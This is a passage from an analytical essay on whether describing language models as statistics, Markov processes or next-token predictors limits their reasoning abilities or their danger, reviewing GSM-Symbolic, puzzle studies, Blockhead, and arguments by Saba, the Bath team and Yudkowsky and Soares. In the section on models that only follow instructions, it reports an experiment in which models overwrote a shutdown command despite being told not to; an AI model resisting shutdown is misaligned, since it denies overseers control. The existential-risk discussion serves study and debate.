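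In fact, any computer with finite memory fits the description. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, so its memory can be in 2^(128 billion) states, or about 10^(38.5 billion). If nobody touches the keyboard, the next state depends only on the current one. A laptop that runs a program for checking mathematical proofs is thus a Markov process in which every probability is 0 or 1, and it follows the rules of logic without exception. Being a Markov process can't be what stops a system from being logical. (To conclude that it does, just because the description sounds simple, would be an instance of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.)

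The remaining claim, that nothing enforces logic in a language model, is correct about guarantees, since neither the equations nor the training objective ensures that a model's output is valid. But a system can follow a rule even if nothing guaranteed that it would learn the rule. Gradient descent doesn't always find working weights for XOR, but when it does, the network is right on all four inputs every time. For a language model, we would have to measure how small ε_T and δ_r are, and on which problems.

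Højer favours such measurements but says they would only show how stable the kernel is. If so, even a model with ε_T and δ_r of zero on every problem would not count as reasoning. The claim is then about what the word "reasoning" means rather than what the model can do. Someone could accept Højer's terminology and still expect language models to solve any problem that people solve by reasoning.

### The even process

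A fixed context window does impose one limit, which Shalizi illustrates with the *even process*. In this process, a machine with two states, A and B, produces a string of 0s and 1s. In state A, it either outputs 0 and stays in A or outputs 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In state B, it always outputs 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in runs of even length, so a sequence such as 010 never occurs.

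An observer predicting this machine needs to remember only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, which takes a single bit. A model that sees only the last four symbols can work this out after 0111. There have been three 1s, so the machine is in state B and the next symbol must be 1. After 1111 the model can't tell whether the number is odd or even, because the run may have started before the window did. A longer window has the same problem whenever a run of 1s fills it.

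The limit rarely matters for this process. For an even number k, the chance that the last k symbols are all 1s is 2^(−k/2), which is about 3% for a window of 10 symbols and about one in 10^15 for a window of 100. Shalizi's point is more that a finite-order model can keep adding special rules for longer contexts as it gets more data, but never arrives at the two-state description that makes the process almost trivial. He admits he has no idea what this implies in practice. A neural network doesn't have to store every context separately, and could in principle work out whether a run's length is odd or even, provided the run fits in the window.

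A model can overcome this limit by writing intermediate steps. Suppose it writes "A" or "B" after each symbol to record the machine's state. Each new note depends only on the previous note and the latest symbol, so a window of a few tokens is enough for a run of any length. The whole text, including the notes, still comes from a finite-order Markov model. But if a program deletes the notes, the remaining 0s and 1s can follow the even process exactly, which no finite-order Markov model of the 0s and 1s alone can do.

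This works only if the symbols arrive one at a time, between the notes, and the notes are right. If someone pastes in a run longer than the window, the start is gone before the model writes anything. If each note is correct with probability 0.999, the chance of getting through a run of 1,000 symbols without a mistake is only about 37%, and after a mistake the record stays wrong until another mistake or the next 0 corrects it. With written notes, then, the limit depends on how reliable the model is, which experimenters can test.

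### Altered arithmetic questions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, then tested 25 models on them. They also made versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that looks relevant but isn't.

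In the hardest version with extra conditions, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes, $0.50 until minute 25 and $0.30 after that, with a 25% discount if the bill is over $10. A 60-minute call costs $18. In the best-known question with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

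The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, as Mirzadeh and colleagues report them.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

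Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and imitated steps from their training data. Their evidence was that scores varied between versions of the test that required the same reasoning, were usually lower than on the original questions, and fell sharply when a question contained an irrelevant remark.

The variation is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 versions differed by more than 12 points. But if a coin that lands heads 79% of the time were tossed 100 times in each of 50 rounds, its best and worst rounds would typically differ by about 18 points. Any model that makes occasional mistakes will vary like this, so we learn little from the variation beyond the fact that the model makes mistakes.

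Critics have also questioned the drop from the original questions to the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact and found the drop statistically significant for most models. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov object that this score is only an estimate, based on a sample of questions. A model that is right 85% of the time in the long run will usually score between 78 and 92 on a set of 100. When they allowed for this, the drops were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but don't think more statistical testing would add much. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluates 20 of the openly available models with a method that allows for differences between questions. It finds that the drops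 are often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset, though it also identifies some specific kinds of failure.

The effect of irrelevant remarks is much too large for chance to explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation, that many of the remarks are not clearly irrelevant. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so the rerun used 945 new ones written in the same style by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On these, GPT-4o and two newer models showed almost the same drop as in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose remarks it judged truly irrelevant, such as one that some of the boys in a question are siblings of some of the girls. It removed questions with remarks like one that three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On those 117 questions, the drop was between 0 and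 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This result is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but ambiguity may not explain all of it. The remarks that one language model classifies as clearly irrelevant may be the same ones that other models ignore easily. Ambiguity also doesn't explain the mistake in the kiwi problem, since small kiwis still count toward the total. The 2024 models made some real mistakes of the kind that Mirzadeh and colleagues describe, though fewer than the headline figures suggest.

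### Puzzles with many steps

Højer cites a second study from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They gave increasingly large puzzles to models that write long chains of thought. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Giving them the algorithm for the solution didn't help much.

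In a reply, Lawsen pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also noted that a full list of moves for the larger tower puzzles would exceed the models' output limit, and that models could write a short program to produce the list.

The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. If a model knows the right procedure and carries out each move correctly with probability 0.999, it will finish ten disks without a mistake about 36% of the time and 15 disks practically never. We would therefore expect a sudden collapse from a slightly unreliable system that follows the correct rule, as well as from one that only matches patterns. Such unreliability would also explain why supplying the algorithm made little difference, since the model would already know the algorithm and fail only in carrying it out.

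### Consistency in current models

The models in these studies are now old. The most relevant evidence on current models is *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), in which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measure how reliably 18 models answer 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four closely related ones. In one question, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign in a picture. In another, it has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

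The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, each of them got at least one right answer in every group of related questions. But when a group counted only if the model answered every question in it correctly on every try, the five averaged 86%. Some of the smaller, faster models did far worse on this measure, and one scored 18.6%.

Part of the drop from about 97% to 86% is expected, because four independent tries that each have a 97% chance of success will all succeed only 89% of the time. The exam is also harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a starting question that at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries. Google reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made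 significant progress on the exam over the following six months.

A model that gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next is not applying a correct rule flawlessly, though some of the variation comes from the program that picks tokens at random, not the network. But this doesn't show that there is no rule, since people who know how to add sometimes get a sum wrong. It helps to look at where the mistakes occur. If a model only matches patterns, it should do worse on questions that differ from its training text, even when they are no harder. If it follows a rule but slips, it should do worse on longer problems, including familiar ones. The 2024 results show signs of both. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text and symbols. This suggests that the best models now fail at easy questions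 mostly because they misread the picture, and less often because they reason badly.

People are inconsistent too. Højer takes the idea of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people violate it. In an experiment they published in 1981, 72% of participants preferred a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews similar findings about exams. In a study from 1912–13, teachers who marked identical papers gave marks dozens of points apart. In a more recent one, 28 graders who shared a marking scheme hardly agreed, and were inconsistent even when they re-marked papers they had already marked.

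We don't conclude from this that teachers can't reason, so inconsistency alone can't show that language models can't. But marking an exam takes judgement, unlike counting the mugs, which most people would get right every time. The models get different things wrong than we do, which makes it harder to guess when to trust them.

Kelly and colleagues note that models with these weaknesses have also contributed to computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes equations and the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A proof-checking program rejects an invalid step no matter what produced it, so it can provide the guarantee of logic that Højer finds missing from the model. A model that is often wrong can still produce correct mathematics if it keeps trying until a proof passes. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lack of built-in logic severely limits what such a system can do. But most questions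 that people ask a chatbot have no such checker, so the model's mistakes reach the user.

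## The case that the description leaves abilities open

Critics argue that a true description of a language model's parts needn't settle what the whole model can do. They therefore reject as invalid the argument that a model can't reason because it only multiplies and adds numbers. Many people infer limits from the mechanism in this way as a shortcut, because measuring how often a model is right takes work and researchers have to start again with each new model.

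### The missing premise

The *redescription fallacy*, as Millière and Buckner call it, is concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because one can describe its workings in simpler terms, such as "linear algebra" or "next-token prediction". In their example, a piano consists of hammers that strike strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony.

A valid version of the argument would have three steps:

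1. Everything the system does consists of operations of a certain kind.
2. No arrangement of such operations can do X.
3. So the system can't do X.

The fallacy is to go straight from step 1 to step 3. Step 2 would connect them, but it needs its own proof or at least some evidence.

Sometimes a description of how something works does show what it can't do. A pianist can't make a held note swell, as a violinist can, because nothing adds energy to the string once the hammer has left it. Similarly, a network of pure averages and rising thresholds provably can't compute XOR. In both cases, someone can name a specific task and show why the parts can't perform it in any arrangement. Someone who says "it's only statistics" has done neither. The XOR proof also shows how narrow such results can be, since it no longer applies if the network has even one negative weight.

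In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn offered a more ambitious version of step 2. They held that thought consists of parts that people can recombine, and that neural networks lack representations with such parts. A network would either fail to account for this feature of thought or succeed only by implementing a system of symbols and rules. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers later tested whether networks do fail. In a 2018 test called SCAN, a network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions (JUMP JUMP), including commands that combine familiar words in new ways. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations, but many transformers have since reached good to perfect scores, some with changes to their design or training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that the successful networks implement symbols and rules, but they would then be accepting that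 the networks have the ability and disputing only how they achieve it.

### What shaped a system and what goes on inside it

A common form of the fallacy is to conclude that all language models really do is predict tokens, because they learn by predicting the next token. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that this confuses the process that shaped a system with the processes inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is thinking about steps such as carrying the one, not about surviving or reproducing.

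Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off, because AI's closest counterpart to evolution is the company that designs the model. He thinks next-token prediction corresponds better to *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what its senses will detect next and adjusting its connections to predict better. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because adding helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". People who can add would then be predictors in much the same sense as language models.

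He also gives an example of something that training for prediction can produce and that nobody could have worked out from the phrase "next-token predictor". Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found that it represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares them by a kind of rotation.

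The argument succeeds against the inference from training, even if predictive coding is wrong, because evolution is a sufficient counterexample. But Alexander also says that what training has built looks like "good, normal thinking" in both humans and AIs. Separating the levels can't establish this, because training for prediction could produce either a procedure for addition or a store of remembered sums, and one has to look inside the model to find out which.

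Lin distinguishes the training objective from the deployed system, which includes the instructions, tools and people around the model. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the AI assess each case independently before the AI combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the workflow rather than to a change in the model.

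Lin also distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from the text a program draws from them. This distinction bears on the complaint that AI can only give average answers. Suppose a model gives an unusual but excellent answer a probability of 2%. A program that always picks the most probable answer will never produce it, but one that draws 100 answers has an 87% chance of producing it at least once. If another program can score the answers, the system can keep the best one. FunSearch, which pairs a language model with such a scoring program, has discovered new mathematical constructions.

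### Arguments from failure

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two more careful arguments that language models lack mental states and capacities. Two of its four authors work at Google. The paper is about minds, but people use the same arguments about abilities.

The *robustness strategy* uses a model's failures to judge what explains its successes. Suppose a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only as well as chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers, because someone who understood arithmetic would pass the other tests too. Likewise, if a model fails a task that some ability would be enough to pass, that ability becomes a worse explanation of the model's successes. *GSM-Symbolic* uses altered arithmetic questions to test for such failures.

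Grzankowski and colleagues accept the reasoning in principle but point out that a failure can have other causes. Early chatbots often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters, and the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. An underlying ability (*competence*) doesn't always show in what someone does on one occasion (*performance*). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question. It adds that success on a single test doesn't establish an ability either.

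Another failure involves an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his injured son says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even in versions where the mother had died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily say two, although the story is about Noah. They match the question to a familiar one too quickly, but nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

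It is also hard to say how different a test question has to be from a model's training data. A model might succeed from memory if only the names have changed, but it might fail for reasons unrelated to the ability if everything has changed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that failing where people succeed would prove that a model lacks an ability only if the ability were all or nothing, but people have cognitive abilities to different degrees.

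These replies could excuse any failure, so they need checking case by case. The explanation of the strawberry mistake is a good one because it can be tested. If it is right, the model should do better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. The cause makes no difference to a user who needs the letters counted, but it matters more to someone trying to predict what models will do next, because developers can remove an obstacle like this without improving the model's reasoning.

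### Arguments from origin

The *etiological strategy* starts from what produces a model's behaviour, either its training or its mechanism. In one version, the argument is that we don't need to suppose that the model reasons or has beliefs, because we already know that it multiplies matrices to predict the next token.

Grzankowski and colleagues say this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the mechanical one is better. Often they don't compete. Most people accept both nerve signals and thirst as explanations of why a person reaches for a glass. Similarly, predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so a model might do it by having learned arithmetic.

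The mechanical explanation, "it multiplies matrices," is simpler, but we learn very little from it because it fits every output equally well, right or wrong. If we instead say that the model has learned to add, this implies that it will get new sums right, which we can check. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the prediction that small changes to a question will confuse the model doesn't come from the mechanical explanation alone. It comes from a further hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns, and matrix multiplication is compatible with both that hypothesis and its opposite.

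In the other version of the argument, the origin rules out the mental explanation. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model has no model of its reader's mind because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But training on human preferences rewards responses that people like, and a model of what readers want would help produce them. Bender and colleagues would have to show that no such model has developed. Other arguments of this type depend on disputed theories, such as the theory that only something with a body can feel pain.

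The strategy works better against claims about consciousness than against claims about abilities. A model's training text is full of people describing their feelings, which is plausibly enough to explain why the model can write "I am in pain", so such statements are poor evidence that it feels anything. But when a model writes a correct proof, the proof is direct evidence of ability, because the model has done what it was claimed to be able to do.

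Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither strategy provides a "knock-down case", and they call the prospects of the exclusion arguments bleak. They think we may cautiously attribute beliefs and desires to language models, in the undemanding sense of internal states that represent something and play the right role in behaviour. They are much more reluctant to attribute consciousness. They also give some weight, though not decisive weight, to the fact that so many people naturally attribute mental states to these models. This seems to be the weakest part of their case, because people are easy to fool.

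### Blockhead

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block tells this story in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) and then asks whether a machine could pass every such test and still have no intelligence.

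Block's example is Blockhead, a machine that looks up its replies in a huge table. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers lists all the ones in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, chooses one at random and prints its next line. This machine could chat sensibly for an hour about anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it exhibits belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

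Block considers the objection that such a table would be far too big to build. He replies that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and a definition has to hold for machines that are merely possible. He doesn't require intelligent beings to work as we do, and would count Martians with very different mental mechanisms as intelligent. He claims only that some mechanisms, such as looking everything up, rule intelligence out.

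Not everyone agrees that the table is obviously stupid. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating its answers in advance and storing them. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that if a program could model a human mind, one could in principle convert it into Blockhead's table automatically, without anyone thinking up the replies. He doesn't see why the program should lose its intelligence when it is converted. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also objects to Block, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it isn't intelligent.

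Who is right hardly matters to a question about abilities, because Blockhead can hold an hour's conversation by definition, whatever we call it. The inner workings matter for real systems because nobody can test one on every input. Like the chess network that relied on memorised positions, any table people could actually build would fail at the first conversation left out of it, however well it had done until then.

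Millière and Buckner have good reason to treat mere retrieval as the null hypothesis for a language model. They cite experiments in which networks memorised random labels for huge numbers of examples, where there was no rule to find. A language model is too small to store all its training text, but as the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro points out in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), it could still have memorised the questions in a particular test.

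### The comparison with brains

Some people argue that a neural network can't think because it only adds and multiplies. A popular reply is that a brain only passes electrical and chemical signals between cells. This comparison shows that the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that people can't think, but the conclusion could still be true. It's equally invalid to argue that a pocket calculator can't write a novel because it consists of simple switches, yet a pocket calculator can't write one. We know that brains can reason because people do it, and we need separate evidence to know whether a neural network can.

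Networks also differ from brains. According to *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026), only a transformer's formal neurons and the signals between them closely resemble anything in the brain. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) notes that backpropagation and attention have no clear biological counterparts. Models also need far more data than people do. A child who heard 5,000 words a day would have heard about 18 million by the age of ten, and the training text of Llama 3.1 405B was roughly 800,000 times as long. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) points out that small changes to a task that wouldn't trouble a person can disrupt a model's performance.

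Some of these differences probably matter more than others. It isn't clear that lacking electrical spikes would prevent a network from doing anything. Needing huge amounts of data is a more obvious handicap, at least in subjects where little data exists. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) emphasises that people learn continually, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Its argument is about consciousness, but the difference could also limit what a model can do in a job that takes months to learn. However, the software around a model can save notes and put them back into its input later, so what Lin calls the system can retain things that the model's weights don't. We would have to test whether that is a good enough substitute for learning on the job.

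### What would change someone's mind

Gilestro accuses some sceptics of holding a view that no evidence could refute. He says they concede that a model performs well but call the performance mimicry, and would say the same of any better performance. He proposes that sceptics state in advance what test result would change their minds. The test should be feasible, and passing it should count equally as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal.

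Gilestro's main example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that language models lack intelligence because intelligence requires processing meanings and the models process only the form of a text. The argument is valid, but Gilestro objects that Floridi offers no way to detect whether a system processes meanings, so nothing a model does could count as evidence against Floridi's view. Gilestro says he would withdraw the objection if Floridi supplied such a test.

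The charge is fair if someone uses such an argument to predict what models can't do, but less fair if they are only explaining how they use a word, since definitions aren't supposed to be refutable. Højer's refusal to call even a perfectly consistent Markov kernel a reasoner may be such a definition. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes both kinds of claim. Its claim that a model doesn't understand what an explanation is would be hard to test. But it also says that a model outputs the typical causes of typical effects in its training data instead of reasoning about causes. One could test that by describing an invented machine in which familiar faults have unfamiliar effects, and asking the model what has gone wrong.

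Gilestro exempts some sceptics from his accusation, such as those who say a model's words lack *grounding*, a connection to perception and action. He thinks this is a legitimate question that experiments can address, provided the sceptic says what would count as grounding.

People who credit models with human-like abilities can make their claims just as hard to refute. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) defines "glosslighting" as using a familiar word that suggests a human ability, then falling back on a narrow technical definition when someone objects. The paper that popularised chain of thought left open whether the network was actually "reasoning", but its title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues say glosslighting can mislead people even when no one intends to deceive them.

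The distinction between competence and performance can also make a view immune to evidence, if someone credits every success to understanding and blames every failure on tokens or a badly worded question. Gilestro himself defines intelligence as roughly the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, which makes any system with that capacity intelligent by definition, though he accepts that sceptics may want a richer concept. He also suggests asking which failures should lower our opinion of a model. For instance, someone who says that a model has learned to add could agree in advance to give up the claim if the model gets most 30-digit sums wrong, even with each digit as a separate token and plenty of room for working.

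The claim that the description leaves abilities open is much weaker than the claim that models have them, and it doesn't predict that a model will succeed at any task. A critic could refute it for a particular ability, but only by proving that no arrangement of a transformer's operations can perform the task.

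## Arguments from the mechanism to the size of the danger

People who say that AI is harmless because it is only statistics rarely explain how the conclusion follows. A few researchers have explained it, and their arguments are easier to assess when broken into premises. Some premises are empirical, so evidence could disprove them. Others are conceptual and depend on how someone uses words such as "know" and "dangerous".

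### Models that only follow instructions

In August 2024, the University of Bath (2024) announced that language models pose no existential threat to humanity. The announcement presented a study by researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, led by Iryna Gurevych. They studied emergent abilities, which larger models have without being specifically trained for them and smaller models lack. For example, some models could answer questions about social situations without being trained to. Surprises like this worried people because an even larger model might turn out to be good at something dangerous.

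Gurevych's team attributed these abilities mainly to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives the input "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and answers 12, because the examples add one to each ordinary sum.

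Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a member of the team at Bath, explains what he thinks follows from the study in a post for policymakers, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. Together, the post and the announcement give this argument:

1. In-context learning, memory and a good command of language account for everything that language models can do. (Empirical.)
2. A system with only these abilities needs explicit instructions for all but the simplest tasks. (Empirical, though Tayyar Madabushi presents it as part of what following examples means.)
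3. So language models won't develop complex reasoning or planning on their own as they grow. (An empirical prediction.)
4. They could threaten humanity's existence only if they did. (Empirical in principle, but the experiments did not test it.)
5. So they pose no existential threat, and remain "controllable, predictable and safe".

Bonial and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on weighted sums. They also reject the stochastic parrot view, because models can learn things from their input that weren't in the training data. For example, after seeing the invented phrase "winking at pringles" used once to mean indulging in frivolity, models could interpret new sentences that used it. They say their own account would be incomplete if a model still solved unfamiliar problems when researchers had changed the prompts to rule out help from the training data. This makes their position much easier to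 test than the claim that AI is only statistics.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a model is safe because it needs instructions. A model that can help with a cyberattack only when asked is not much safer if anyone can ask. The University of Bath acknowledges misuse, such as fraud and fake news, but treats it as separate from the question of existential risk. It also expects larger models to get better at following detailed prompts. If so, a malicious person could do more with a larger model, even one that never does anything unasked.

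A model can also write instructions for itself. A person might give an agent only a general aim. The model then writes a list of steps, which becomes part of its input and can be as explicit as anything a person would have typed. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, note that an agent asked to solve a coding problem may decide to download a software library that nobody mentioned. The October 2026 version of the paper by Bonial and colleagues excludes agents and systems with tools from its claims, because extra memory, feedback and computation can change what a model can do. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves out many of the systems that people worry about.

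"Controllable" is also a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A model that needs instructions might still disobey some of them. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models working through maths problems received a request to shut down, and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even when the researchers had told them not to. The announcement also called language models "predictable", but its own forecast that they were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills has held up poorly.

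Gurevych was more cautious than the headline or Tayyar Madabushi, who said that the tests clearly demonstrated the absence of emergent complex reasoning. She said only that the evidence didn't support its emergence, and added that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Her claim concerns the evidence available in 2024, so it could be right even if later models do reason. Although both disagree with people who fear extinction, Gurevych recommended more research on other risks, including fake news, and Tayyar Madabushi writes that the threat of cheap, fluent propaganda to democracies can't be overstated.

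### A system that cannot tell what is true

The computer scientist Walid Saba goes further. In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the Communications of the ACM website from the time of GPT-4, he tries to reassure an imaginary aunt who has heard that AI might destroy humanity. His argument is roughly this:

1. To be dangerous, a system must decide on a harmful goal and devise a plan with subgoals. (Conceptual.)
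2. Before it moves on from one subgoal, it must know that it has achieved it. (Conceptual.)
3. To know this, it must be able to decide what is now true that wasn't true before. (Conceptual.)
4. A language model can't decide what is true. (Empirical or conceptual, depending on what "decide" means.)
5. So a language model can't be dangerous.

Saba distinguishes danger from the harm that hurricanes, rocks and knives can do. He says danger requires intelligence, which for him includes beliefs, desires and intentions. The word can be used this way, but then a virus isn't dangerous, and Aunt Edna presumably wants to know whether AI could hurt her. Saba allows that it could if people trusted everything it told them.

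The word "know" causes a bigger problem. A program that tries one password after another until it gets into an account has to detect when a password has worked, but it only has to check the server's reply to do so. If "know" means no more than this, Saba is right that a plan with several steps requires knowledge, but an agent can have that knowledge too. For instance, an agent can check that it has written a file by running a command that lists the files in the folder, which returns the result as text.

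Alternatively, "know" could mean having a conscious belief. Language models may well lack conscious beliefs, but carrying out a plan doesn't require them, since chess programs win games without any. I can't find a sense of "know" in which carrying out a plan requires knowing things and a language model with tools can't know them.

Saba argues that a language model cannot know anything because it "only computes multiplication and weighted addition". This is the redescription fallacy again. His better argument is that models take in text without being able to tell which parts are true. Training on prediction alone rewards a model for repeating a common falsehood where people usually repeat it, so we should expect mistakes.

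Unreliable judgement protects people only partly from long harmful plans, and the protection weakens as models improve. If an agent judges correctly 95% of the time whether a step has worked, it will get through a 20-step plan without a misjudgement about 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy, it will do so about 82% of the time.

The argument would also rule out harmless plans. Its premises about knowledge and truth apply equally to a plan to repair a computer program, which also has subgoals. If all the premises were true, no language model could carry out a programming job with several dependent steps. Language model agents now do this routinely, so at least one of the premises must be false.

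### "Just math"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold nearly the opposite view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they answer the question *Aren't AIs "just math"?* by saying that this is like calling humans "just biochemistry". The page includes a joke picture with advice to survive a tiger attack by remembering that the tiger is only atoms and biochemical reactions.

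Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI is a physical machine whose operations people can describe mathematically. It can affect the world if its outputs reach human readers or robot bodies. The simplicity of its operations also does not limit what they can represent. A file of 1s and 0s can hold a picture of a flower, although neither a 1 nor a 0 resembles a flower.

The tiger example is a good answer to someone who says that mathematics can't hurt anyone. But like the comparison between networks and brains, it shows only that this argument is invalid, not that AI is dangerous. Hamsters are also only biochemistry, and they pose little danger to people.

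Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim in their answer to *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* They imagine a transcript on the internet in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. To predict the professor's answer, they argue, a model would have to predict how the professor thinks about physics. They conclude that an AI that could do this for answers it had never seen must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

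This is a conditional claim, and training doesn't guarantee that any model meets the condition. Suppose the professor's answer has ten tokens, and all but one, a number, are predictable phrasing. A model that predicts the phrasing perfectly but guesses evenly among ten possible numbers has a loss of about 2.30 on the number, or 0.23 per token over the whole answer. Working out the number would remove this loss, so training does favour learning physics. But most of the improvement available to an untrained model comes from learning how professors talk, and a model might never learn the physics.

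Yudkowsky and Soares also point to reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training makes the model's outputs tend towards certain results, which they call steering. For example, if ChatGPT were only predicting text, it might assign a high probability to a swear word at the end of a dirty joke, but its later training leads it to a different punchline.

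How well a system steers matters more to its danger than the arithmetic behind it, because a system that steers well towards the wrong result can do a lot of damage. But showing that a system is dangerous also requires evidence that it steers towards something harmful, that it is capable enough to succeed, and that people couldn't stop it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for such claims elsewhere in the book, but someone could accept everything they say about mathematics and tokens and still reject those claims.

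### The submarine

In a 1984 talk, *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. He spent most of the talk complaining about people who expect too much of computers, and he criticized the "dogma" that machines can do whatever we do, only better and more cheaply. He said nothing about dangerous machines.

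In a 2021 post, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Scott Alexander answered a reader who had objected that narrow AI would never lead to superintelligence because there is "no becoming self aware in the algorithms". Alexander replied that someone could study a submarine's plans and correctly prove that there is no swimming in the engine or the reactor, but the submarine could still launch its nuclear missiles at them.

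The analogy works well against Saba, whose argument depends on what counts as knowing and intending, because whether we apply these words to a machine has no effect on what it does. It doesn't work against the researchers at Bath and Darmstadt, who made a claim about what language models can do. Their claim is more like saying that the submarine doesn't have enough fuel to reach the coast. It would be very relevant if true, so the right response is to test it.

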